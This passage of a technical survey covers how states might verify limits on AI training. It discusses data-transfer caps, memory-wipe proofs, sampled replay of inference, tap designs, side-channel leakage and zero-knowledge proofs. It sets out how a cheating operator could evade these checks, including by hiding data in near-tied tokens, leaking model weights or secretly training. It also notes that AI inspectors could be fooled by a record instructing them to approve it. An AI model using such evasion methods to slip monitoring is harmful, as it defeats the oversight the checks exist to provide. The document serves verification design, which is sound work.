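The cap of 125 MB/s would slow training far less for a trillion-weight model, which might fit in a single rack. With Covenant-72B's compression, sending an update would take under four minutes, compared with five minutes of computation between exchanges, and the racks could send one update while they computed the next. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier. The looser cap therefore seems best suited to an agreement against training much bigger models, and poorly suited to one against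 all new training. The company's numbers also come from an analysis generated by an AI system, and it had not built the design or tried to break it when it published the brief.

The design would also reduce inference efficiency more than a simple cap would. Because consecutive messages in a conversation go to different racks, a rack can't reuse its KV cache and has to process the whole conversation again for each message. Tools such as web search and code execution would have to run outside the racks, so developers would need to rebuild some of their products.

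Sarbakysh and Moskvin instead suggest a separate cap for each kind of work, with tight limits on racks that handle text and looser ones on racks that handle images. A meter alone can't show whether the bytes leaving an "image rack" are images, so these caps would work much better alongside network taps and replay, which check the content.

### What memory wipes add

A cap on data transfer still lets the chips inside a rack adjust weights indefinitely, and the DiLoCo training method makes use of this. A memory wipe prevents it by forcing the rack to start again from a permitted model.

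To continue a secret training run after a wipe, the rack would have to reload its progress under the data-transfer cap. This is harder than sending occasional compressed updates. Each SparseLoCo update contains only a small part of the changes, but nearly every weight changes over a long run, so the difference between the permitted model and the secretly trained one grows to about the size of the model itself. For a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, restoring that difference at 10 MB/s would take 28 hours. If the verifier required a wipe every 12 hours, a rack could receive at most 432 gigabytes between wipes, less than half of what it needs.

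Together, the two measures force a cheater to keep the model on every rack close to the permitted one. This could slow training far more than a cap alone, although nobody has tested the combination. Better compression of the accumulated changes would weaken the effect. The wipes must happen more than once a day for this to work, so each one has to be fast.

### How to prove that memory is empty

The verifier can't trust a direct reading of the rack's memory, because the prover's own hardware would produce it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an alternative called a proof of secure erasure. The prover must fill all its memory with data the verifier chooses, then show that the data is there. If the new data takes up all the space, no old data can remain.

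The verifier could send random data over the network, but filling a whole rack's memory and disks, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours on a 400-gigabit link. Amodo Design instead has the verifier send a short random seed, from which the prover computes the data. But a prover could then keep its secret files, store only the seed and compute each answer when the verifier asks for it.

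The protocol prevents this by making the answers slow to compute. It arranges the memory locations in a graph, where each location depends on several earlier ones, its "parents". The value stored at location $n$ is

$$L(n) = H\big(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the parents, and $\|$ means joining the values end to end. Nobody can compute a value without first computing the values of its parents, and their parents, and so on back.

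Once the memory is full, the verifier asks for the contents of random locations and allows only enough time to look them up. The proof is secure if a cheater cannot compute enough hashes before the deadline to reconstruct a missing value. Amodo Design allowed one millisecond for a reply. Its processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the company built graphs in which reconstructing each tested value required at least 65,536.

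The prover also has to fill all of its storage before the questions begin. If it erased one disk at a time, it could keep its files by moving them to a disk that wasn't being erased.

### How long a wipe takes

Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips. The prover spends most of the work computing intermediate values that it later discards because they would be too easy to reconstruct. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) of memory with a single large graph would take about 61 hours, because the prover must compute more than 2,000 times as many values as it stores. Splitting the memory into smaller graphs and computing them in parallel is much faster. The estimate for this approach, scaled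 up to a GB200 tray without its disks, is 43 minutes.

The disks are much slower. Amodo Design took an hour and 35 minutes to fill a one-terabyte drive. The drive's advertised speed was 4,000 MB/s, but its actual speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160 MB/s. The company's headline figure of about 24 hours is a projection from this one drive to a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks, not a measurement from wiping a rack. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the time considerably.

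How much would remain unwiped is less clear. Amodo Design expects to get the remainder below one gibibyte with a minimal operating system, but on one reading of its estimates, about 110 terabytes would remain across a full rack. The smaller figure seems to count memory that the software needs in order to run, and the larger one seems to count hidden space on the disks. Disks contain spare storage that the computer can't normally address, and a prover willing to reprogram the disk's controller might hide data there. If the larger figure is even roughly right, a wipe that leaves disks in the rack fails badly, because 110 terabytes can hold many copies of a trillion-weight model.

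A Plan A co-author replied to these problems with several faster designs. The simplest keeps disks out of the racks and reloads permitted weights over a fast link from a store outside. This removes the slow writing and the hidden space, leaving something like the 43-minute wipe. Wiping the racks twice a day would put them out of service for about 6 percent of the time, plus the time to reload.

He also suggests erasing the working memory by cutting the power, since this kind of memory loses its contents without electricity. But the contents can linger for a while, so the power would have to stay off until they are gone.

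He also proposed reusing the back-end links to connect racks to a few servers that the verifier controls. A server would pick a rack at random, fill its memory with random data and check that the rack returned the data correctly. A GB200 rack has about 30 terabytes of memory apart from its disks, so at 4 terabytes per second the data would take about eight seconds in each direction. He estimated that the whole procedure would take minutes, which seems reasonable if the links are that fast. But it would require putting back some of the cables removed under the interconnect limits, and inspectors would have to check that they led only to the verifier's servers. All three designs are still only suggestions.

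### What could still get through

Even with a perfect cap on data transfer and frequent memory wipes, a rack could still train a small model or make small changes to a large one. Developers often make small changes with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The resulting file can be a tiny fraction of the model's size, so neither the cap nor the wipes would hinder this training much. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that interconnect limits may not be effective against LoRA or reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, and leave both to future work.

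An undeclared cable or a hidden wireless transmitter would defeat both measures, since a rack could use it to exchange gradients and recover its progress after a wipe. Network switches also have memory, which Amodo Design hasn't yet worked out how to erase. For its own design, Lucid Computing proposes cameras, sealed enclosures around the servers, an initial inspection of the machines and random checks afterward. It also suggests that each side could build its own limiter and install the two one after the other on the same cable. Either device could then enforce the cap alone, so neither government would have to trust the other's hardware to do it.

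## How can sampled recomputation show that chips ran only inference?

Replay checks which model a rack is running, something interconnect limits and memory wipes do not establish. Replaying all the computation would take a second data center, so the verifier replays only a small random sample.

### From a prompt to a verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, follows such a request through his proposed system, which works roughly like this:

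1. The prompt enters a group of racks over the front-end network, and the response leaves the same way. A network tap on the cable computes a hash of each group of packets, the small units in which networks carry data.
2. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes, which the verifier stores with their time of arrival. These commitments bind the prover to the original data.
3. The prover keeps the data itself, along with a manifest that lists which prompts and responses lie behind each hash.
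4. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to deliver the data behind them to a replay server inside the data center, together with the model and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
5. The replay server hashes the data to confirm that it is the original, runs the model on the prompt and compares the result with the recorded response. Only a short verdict leaves the building.

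The manifest is necessary because the tap hashes the raw stream without regard to where one response ends and the next begins. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two responses are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers the whole first response and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover has to deliver both prompts, and the replay server has to reproduce all 150 packets. Covering more packets with each hash means storing fewer hashes but repeating more computation per check. A single hash could cover a month of traffic, but checking it would require repeating all the computation that produced that traffic.

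Storing the data is cheap by the standards of AI data centers. A prover with 100,000 chips that stored a wasteful 200 bytes per token would accumulate about 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center.

If the prover cannot produce data that matches the hash, it fails the check outright, because it was responsible for keeping the data. If the data matches but the replay gives a different response, the prover may have used a forbidden model, but it may also have recorded the wrong software version, or a chip may have malfunctioned. Cankaya proposes that the parties investigate these cases under rules they agree on beforehand.

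### How the tap avoids a jointly trusted processor

The tap reads unencrypted traffic, so one built by the verifier might leak the prover's secrets, while one built by the prover might send hashes of invented data. A chip that both sides trust would address both risks, but Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

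Cankaya and colleagues instead let the verifier supply the processor that computes the hashes and let the prover watch everything the processor sends. The hashes leave the tap as light in a glass fiber. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fibers fused together, divides the light so that the verifier and the prover receive the same signal. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice any extra data. The splitter contains no electronics, so inspectors from both sides can examine it.

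The verifier's processor could still hide a message in the exact timing of its light pulses. To prevent this, a device built by the prover receives the hashes and sends them on at fixed times. Because this device could alter the hashes, a second splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the verifier's processor for comparison.

The prover could hide messages in the outgoing traffic. Besides content, packets carry addressing information, and some of its fields hold arbitrary numbers. A device called an active warden overwrites these fields with random values. But whoever chose the random values could also use them to send messages, so the two sides choose them together. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the warden combines them bit by bit. Neither side can control the result if the other chose its number at random. Both can check through splitters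 that the warden used the right values.

A hash also conceals its data only if the data is hard to guess. If each hash covered a few tokens, the verifier could hash every likely phrase and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could identify meaningful sequences of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time removes this problem. Cankaya and colleagues present the device as a design that still needs testing.

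### How many records does the verifier need to check?

Suppose the verifier checks each record with probability $q$, and $k$ of the records are false. Each false record escapes with probability $1 - q$, so all of them escape with probability $(1-q)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

If the verifier checks one record in 1,000, then $q$ is 0.1 percent. The probability of catching a prover with 1,000 false records is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. With 3,000 false records, it is about 95 percent.

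| False records | Chance of detection, checking 0.1% | Chance of detection, checking 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the same formula with the roles exchanged. If a share $p$ of all records is false and the verifier checks $n$ records at random, the chance of detection is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of detecting a prover that falsifies 0.1 percent of its records, regardless of the total number of records.

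Large data centers are harder to check than small ones because inference-only verification depends more on the absolute amount of false computation than on its share, and even 0.1 percent of a large data center's work is a lot of computation. According to figures Cankaya cites, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, handles about two trillion tokens a day, or about 330 million requests of roughly 6,000 tokens each. A sample of 3,200 would cover only about one in 100,000 of those requests.

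Even checking one record in 100,000 would be enough to catch a large training run. A prover that disguised training on a trillion tokens as ordinary requests of 6,000 tokens would need about 170 million false records, and the verifier would expect to sample about 1,600 of them. Small runs are harder to catch. A thousand false records would cover 6 million tokens, which might be enough to lightly adjust an existing model. A verifier checking one record in 1,000 would miss all of them 37 percent of the time, and at one in 100,000 it would almost always miss them.

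The checks need little computing power. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that 3,200 replays take about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind OpenRouter's daily traffic. Checking 0.1 percent of the data center's work would take about 0.1 percent of its computing power, or 1 percent if the replay server were ten times less efficient.

### Random choice and complete records

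The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict which records the verifier will pick. Requiring the prover to commit to all its records before the verifier chooses mostly ensures this. The verifier should also avoid relying on the prover's labels when choosing, since a cheater would make false records look uninteresting. The parties also need to limit how much computation one record can represent. Otherwise, a prover could put a large amount of forbidden work into a few records, and the verifier might pick none of them.

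The calculation also assumes that the verifier recognizes every false record it samples. If replay detects a false record only half the time, the effective sampling rate halves, and the chance of catching at least one of 3,000 false records at $q = 0.1\%$ drops from 95 to 78 percent.

The assumption of complete records is much harder to satisfy. A computation that sends nothing through a tapped cable leaves no record for the verifier to sample, however high the sampling rate. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap at the edge of a data center prevents the results of hidden work from leaving but does not directly prevent the work itself. They add that a prover whose records pass many checks would have had little time or spare hardware for anything else, but this is convincing only if the chips were busy. Demand for chatbots varies over the day, and some chips will be idle at night.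 Cankaya therefore proposes comparing the work in the records with the amount the hardware could have done.

Measuring the current flowing into a chip might provide an independent test of whether it ran only inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of this current with a sensor coil outside the chip. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of idling and inference, then tested whether it flagged training as unusual. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. However, if the operator trains during the initial recording, the model will be fitted to training as well, and the test can then miss training without any warning.

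However, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows mathematically that different workloads can produce exactly the same power trace, since a chip can do more operations on the same power if each one uses less energy. The verifier can therefore calculate only an upper limit on the hidden computation that would fit the readings. Kimpson's test did well against the five disguises he tried, but a prover with time to prepare might find another that defeats it.

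### Why the same prompt can give two answers

Replay is complicated because a computer can give different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt through a large language model 1,000 times and got 80 different responses, even though the model was set to always output its most probable token.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with $1{,}000 + 4$, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same again and ends with 1,000. If it starts with $4 + 4$, it adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The effect is usually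 tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ.

So the response to the contract question can depend on how many other customers were using the chatbot at the time. For embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that changing the batch size changed the numbers by about $10^{-7}$ at 32-bit precision and $10^{-4}$ at 16-bit precision, while repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results. This suggests that a verifier who knows the conditions can predict the differences.

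### Exact replay

Cankaya reaches the same conclusion for language models. He ran several models repeatedly on NVIDIA chips with standard, unmodified software and got bit-for-bit identical results as long as the conditions stayed fixed. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to small integers. He traced the differences in their results to a software routine that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

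For exact replay, the prover therefore has to avoid such routines and record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator split the model across chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly during normal operation, and recording it takes one number per step. The replay server can then repeat the additions in the same order. It may not need the same type of chip, because Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a small model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. He has not yet extended it to "mixture-of-experts" models, the design that most frontier developers use, or to other manufacturers' chips.

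Software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, also allows exact replay. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published such software in 2025. Cankaya estimates that it reduces speed by about 20 percent, while a commenter on Plan A's verification proposals gives the company's figure as 5 percent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims "minimal overhead" for the software behind its V4 models. If that claim also holds for other systems, the slowdown is no longer a strong objection to deterministic software.

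But this software removes one way to detect forbidden work. When rounding depends on batch size, a prover that secretly adds forbidden work to a batch changes the last digits of the legitimate results, and exact replay can detect the change. With the newer software, the added work leaves those results unchanged. Cankaya points out that an agreement might therefore require software whose rounding depends on batch size.

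### Replay with a tolerance

The alternative is to accept differences that rounding can explain and flag larger ones. This suits a verifier that does not have the prover's exact hardware and software.

The method of Karvonen and colleagues relies on how chatbots choose tokens. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise. If the prover reveals the seed, the verifier can add the same noise, and their computers should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, over 98 percent of tokens matched.

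When they differ, the size of the disagreement matters. If $z$ is a token's score with noise, as the verifier computes it, the test measures

$$\delta = z(\text{verifier's token}) - z(\text{prover's token}).$$

The result, $\delta$, is zero for a match and small for a near-tie. A large value suggests that the prover ran something else. The verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds what an honest prover's machines produce. It can feed in a finished response all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it token by token.

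Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They looked for several departures from the declared setup and set the threshold so that 1 percent of honest batches would cause a false alarm. After 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly detected a model whose weights had been compressed from 16 to 4 bits. More subtle changes, such as compressing the model's stored intermediate results, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

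Mixed hardware weakened the test for one of the models. With matching hardware, the test detected both a slight increase in the randomness of the output and one kind of bug that affected 1 percent of tokens. It could no longer reliably detect either when the honest responses came from a mixture of A100 and H200 chips. The researchers left one popular software package out of the main comparison because it differed so much from the others.

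The main gap for an agreement between states is that the experiments used compressed models and faulty settings, whereas a cheater might run a model with slightly retrained weights. Such a model could respond the same way to most prompts and differently only on the subject of the retraining. Exact replay would detect the change whenever it altered the recorded numbers, but a tolerant test might need many samples on that subject.

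False alarms are also a problem. At a rate of 1 percent, 3,200 tests of an honest data center would produce about 32 of them. The verifier can set a stricter threshold or retest with more tokens, but even a few unexplained alarms could do damage if relations between the two states are tense. A verifier that tests every day also needs to keep false alarms from accumulating, a problem that *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) discusses.

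A tolerance also lets the prover hide data in the output by choosing between near-tied tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much data could get through, which Cankaya and colleagues convert to about 0.1 bits per token. This is at least 170 times less than an unchecked response could carry, but a data center with 200,000 chips at full capacity could still send out 5 megabytes per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

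Whether that matters depends on where the taps are. If each rack of 72 chips has its own tap, 5 megabytes per second comes to about 1.8 kilobytes per second for each rack. At that rate, sending the earlier estimate's 27-gigabyte compressed training update would take nearly six months, so the racks could not train together through the hidden channel. If the only taps are around the building, the racks inside can exchange data freely and need the hidden channel only once, to send out the finished model. Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred chips, a compromise that would still let each group train by itself. Exact replay would remove this channel, which is probably the best reason to prefer it.

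### What does a match prove?

A match proves that a particular program, given particular inputs, produces the recorded output, but not that the program was inference. A training step is also a program with inputs and an output, so the replay server could reproduce it perfectly if the prover recorded it carefully enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that commits to intermediate results during training and replays parts of the run in a protected area of a processor, so that a customer can confirm that a company trained a model as promised.

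Someone therefore has to decide whether the replayed program is inference. Reading the code would be enough if the operator were honest, but a cheater could disguise a training algorithm or invent a new one. Computer scientists have also proved that no general method can determine what every program does.

Plan A uses a whitelist so that nobody has to make this judgment for every record. Experts from both sides examine each inference program once, before it is listed, to confirm that it never changes the weights. The parties also list the hashes of the permitted weight files. For each sampled record, the replay server runs the prompt using a listed program and listed weights. If the output matches the record, a permitted model running permitted inference software could have produced it. Cankaya describes checking against the list as "an unambiguous and deterministic task", unlike deciding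 which models belong on it.

The list works only if the permitted programs accept only ordinary inputs. If a program accepted a file of extra weights, such as the small LoRA files from the previous section, a prover could train the file elsewhere and submit it as input. The parties would have to forbid such files or list each one. They could also limit the size of inputs. A million tokens take up about 2 megabytes, while the weights and working data needed to continue training a trillion-weight model take up more than 10 terabytes, so even a generous limit would exclude most training.

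An honest operator would also fail exact replay if it installed a software update before the update was on the list. Operators often change their inference software to make it faster, and Cankaya found that moving between major versions of NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. The experts would have to review updates quickly, or operators would have to run older, slower software.

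Replay can't show what an output was for, even if the list is perfect and the output matches exactly. Rollouts meant for training on hidden chips would pass as easily as the contract summary. To catch them, the verifier would have to read the records and judge their purpose, which is much less clear-cut than comparing hashes.

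## Can the check be made without revealing secrets?

The machine that replays the work needs the prover's prompts, responses and model, all of which the prover wants to keep secret. Either the verifier or the prover could supply this machine, or the prover could provide a cryptographic proof instead of a replay. A machine built by the verifier gives the strongest evidence but puts the most secrets at risk. The other two options would protect secrets better, but it is less clear that they would work or be affordable.

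### What each side wants to protect

The prover's most obvious secret is its model weights, which are very expensive to produce and easy to use once copied. The prover also wants to protect its algorithms, meaning the design of its models and the techniques that make them cheap to train and run. RAND, an American research organization, notes that this knowledge exists in code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes it far harder to contain than weights.

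A data center also handles other people's secrets. Because the verifier picks records at random, a sample from a data center that serves an army will include some of the army's prompts. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that states fear a rival could learn about vulnerabilities in their military or industrial systems, while companies fear losing the ideas that give them a competitive advantage.

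The verifier may have secrets too. Harack gives the example of a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons. The test may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover that knows the test can prepare for it. In an inference-only agreement, the verifier needs secrecy mostly if it screens records for rollouts meant for hidden training chips, since a published screening method would show a cheater how to disguise those rollouts.

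If both sides trusted the AI chips, they could avoid much of this difficulty. Many recent chips support "confidential computing", which runs a program in an encrypted environment and gives outsiders evidence of which program ran. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code before it ran on data they kept private from each other. He considers the technology good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a verification workshop, says that users also have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including their handling of the encryption keys. China would be unlikely to trust an American chip company that much.

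The main proposals therefore don't require a chip that both sides trust:

| Arrangement | What the verifier learns | What it can prove | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on the verifier's hardware | Officially only a verdict, but its machine handles everything | A listed program and model produced the output | Up to about 1% of computing power, plus isolation |
| Replay on the prover's hardware | Hashes, amounts of data and limits on computation | The output needed little input and little computation | Similar replay costs, plus isolation and wipes |
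| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof, and usually the model's architecture | A listed program and model produced the output | About a million times the original computation per proven token, possibly far more |

### Replay on hardware the verifier trusts

If the verifier builds the replay server, it can be sure which program and weights the server uses and compare both with the whitelist. It can also screen the recorded exchanges for their purpose, which the other two arrangements don't easily allow. Cankaya discusses AI "inspectors" that would read a sampled exchange inside the sealed environment and return one of a few fixed answers, such as true, false or unsure. Researchers still have to show that such inspectors are hard to fool, for example with a record that contains instructions to approve it.

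For the prover, this server is the riskiest machine in the building, because a hostile verifier could hide a transmitter in it or encode secrets in its verdicts. Cankaya proposes having at least three small clusters repeat the same work, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A verdict can leave only if the clusters agree, and it contains little more than the hashes of the records in question.

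A hostile machine could still leak information through deliberate disagreements. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one bit, so leaking a ten-kilobyte description of an algorithm would take 80,000 faults. The parties could agree on a maximum number of faults, but it couldn't be zero because machines also malfunction by accident.

The whitelist may reveal secrets even if the hardware doesn't. The experts who review each inference program would learn the model's architecture and some of the techniques that make it fast. Companies could switch to public inference software, but their models might run more slowly, and the software would still have to specify the architecture.

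The parties also have to decide where to put the replay servers. Putting one in every data center keeps sensitive data in the building, but means more machines that could leak. Using a few shared facilities leaves fewer machines to guard, but the prover has to send encrypted data off-site. Harack favors a neutral data center that both sides oversee.

Auditors and companies must both trust the machines used for replay. Lucid Computing considers this the most important difficulty that its own limits on data transfer avoid. These limits require no access to weights or unencrypted prompts, so Lucid presents them as a first phase, with replay to follow.

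### How fast could secrets leak?

The prover can put the replay server in a sealed room and control every cable, but information can also escape through side channels, which are physical effects such as radio waves, sound or changes in power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects examples from earlier research. Ordinary memory chips have sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. Researchers using purpose-built equipment have sent 17 million bits per second as vibrations through about six centimeters of steel. Cooling water can carry sound and electrical signals.

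The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest possible rate for such a channel:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $C$ is the rate in bits per second, $B$ is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and $S/N$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To hold a band of one gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. That is less extreme than it sounds. Tests indicate that some existing enclosures already weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, although an enclosure for AI racks also has to let in air, water and a great deal of power.

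MIRI's example design combines metal enclosures with radio jamming, filters on the power cables, sensors and surprise inspections. Cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and exposes any cable hidden in the pipe. Parts for eight racks would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. MIRI expects such a design to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second, but that figure comes from a three-week study, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it.

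Suppose a replay server leaks one kilobit per second, and somebody wants to steal a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight. A byte is eight bits, so the theft would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{10^{3} \text{ bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} \approx 250 \text{ years.}$$

Compression by a factor of 16, which researchers have achieved with little loss of ability after some further training, would shorten the theft to about 16 years. A factor of 100, which they think may be possible, would shorten it to two and a half years. An agreement meant to last a decade might need a stricter limit, or have to rely on models becoming outdated before the theft is complete.

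An algorithmic idea is much smaller than a model's weights. At 1,000 bits per second, a 10,000-character description, or about 80,000 bits, would leak in 80 seconds. A conversation of 6,000 tokens, at two bytes per token, would take about a minute and a half. In a full day the channel could carry nearly 11 megabytes, as much text as a shelf of books. Isolation at this level protects the weights fairly well but does very little to protect algorithms, user data or military prompts.

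MIRI's design also addresses a somewhat different problem, which is keeping a prover from smuggling data past the network taps. MIRI is optimistic partly because the verifier has to catch a cheating prover only once. But when the prover is guarding a secret from the verifier, one successful leak is enough to lose it. The risk of being caught might still deter the verifier, but the prover can't get a leaked secret back. Cankaya therefore writes that there is "practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier." A replay server is small, though, so the prover could shield it much more heavily than a whole data center.

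Replay can also help the prover keep its weights secret. Rinberg and colleagues designed their version for a company whose inference server is controlled by an attacker. It is meant to limit how much of the weights the attacker could hide in ordinary responses.

### Replay on hardware the prover controls

If the prover supplies the replay server, its secrets never enter a rival's machine. But the verifier can no longer tell which program the server runs. The verifier sees only hashes of the inputs and outputs, the amount of data, and an upper limit on how much the server could have computed in the time it took.

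Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, argue that a verifier can rule out frontier training without seeing confidential information. They rely on a property they call compartmentalization, which means roughly that a data center's work splits into small units that don't depend on each other. The prover divides the recorded traffic into pairs, each with an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, and every pair has to satisfy

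$$|x_i| \le a, \qquad |y_i| \le b, \qquad \text{computation needed to get } y_i \text{ from } x_i \le c.$$

Here $|x_i|$ and $|y_i|$ are the sizes of the input and output, and the parties agree on the limits $a$, $b$ and $c$. Every unit starts from the same frozen files, which contain the model's weights and the inference code. The prover commits to these files in advance. When the verifier picks a pair at random, the replay server must reproduce the output from the frozen files and the input, within the limits.

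Inference fits this description because a chatbot's answer depends on the model and the conversation, not on what the model told other users. A training step, by contrast, depends on all the steps before it.

One of the proposal's authors illustrates the difference with a training run on one trillion tokens, a thirtieth to a hundredth of what developers use for pretraining today. If the cheater presented the whole run as a single unit, that unit would need about a million times as much input as a one-million-token, 2-megabyte prompt and would exceed the computation limit by a similar factor.

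The cheater could instead divide the run into steps that each use no more tokens than an ordinary prompt. But the replay server starts every unit from the frozen files, so the cheater would have to supply the results of all earlier steps as input. These consist of the current weights and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that determines how much each weight changes. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, they take up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes:

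$$\frac{10 \text{ to } 20 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{2 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes}} = 5 \text{ to } 10 \text{ million.}$$

Even if the cheater compressed this data by a factor of 146, as Covenant-72B's developers did with their updates, it would still be more than 30,000 times too large. The parties could therefore set generous limits for inference. The verifier also wouldn't need to recognize training code, which helps against a cheater that invents a new algorithm. Reuter and colleagues argue that their protocols would stop a frontier training run even if the cheater designed its algorithm to pass them.

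That argument still needs adversarial testing. Small training jobs are one weakness, since a LoRA file with a million extra weights, at two bytes each, would fit in a 2-megabyte input. A cheater might also split a large run into millions of tiny calculations, each on its own small piece of the weights. All the pieces would then have to cross the monitored cables repeatedly, so the check would probably also need a cap on total traffic.

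It is also unclear how the verifier would confirm that the frozen model is a permitted one. The prover has committed to the files, but the verifier can't look inside the server to see which files it is using. A prover could freeze a secretly trained model and replace it with a better one every week. To prevent this, the verifier could require the prover to wipe the server, then have a tap hash the files as they load and compare the hashes with the whitelist. This would depend on the memory wipe being reliable.

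The verifier also has to isolate the server from the rest of the data center. Otherwise, the prover could skip the calculation and send the server the recorded answer. Sending a 1,000-token answer, which is about 2 kilobytes, would take only 16 seconds at one kilobit per second, so a leak rate low enough to protect weights for centuries may still be too high here. A strict deadline for each replay would help, as would testing long answers more often.

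### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the replay server altogether. The prover would convince the verifier with a piece of mathematics that the computation was correct, and no device of the verifier's would handle the secret data, apart from the network taps. In the general form that Cankaya gives, the prover shows that it knows a secret $w$ for which

$$C(x, w) = y,$$

where the computation $C$, the input $x$ and the result $y$ are public. To check inference, the secret would include the weights, the prompt and the response, and only their hashes would be public. The prover would show that it knows a model whose hash is on the whitelist, and a prompt and response whose hashes match the tap's records, and that this model gives this response to this prompt.

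It may seem strange that anyone could check a long calculation without repeating it. Freivalds' algorithm, a technique that some proof systems use, shows how this can work for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a language model. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $D$. The verifier picks a random list of numbers $r$ and checks whether

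$$A(Br) = Dr.$$

If each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion steps, while this check takes about 300 million. When all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime $p$, a wrong $D$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. A zero-knowledge proof adds cryptography that hides the matrices while allowing the check.

Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking it. According to Cankaya, a system called ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million weights. The newer zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights processing 2,048 tokens of text. The same chip could probably process that text in under a second without a proof, so zkLLM seems to make the run thousands of times slower.

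But these systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point numbers and round them at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the proof then covers a different computation from the one the chips performed. They think this is acceptable for inference but not for training. Even for inference, the two versions sometimes choose different tokens, and the verifier has to tolerate the differences, which leaves a gap in the check.

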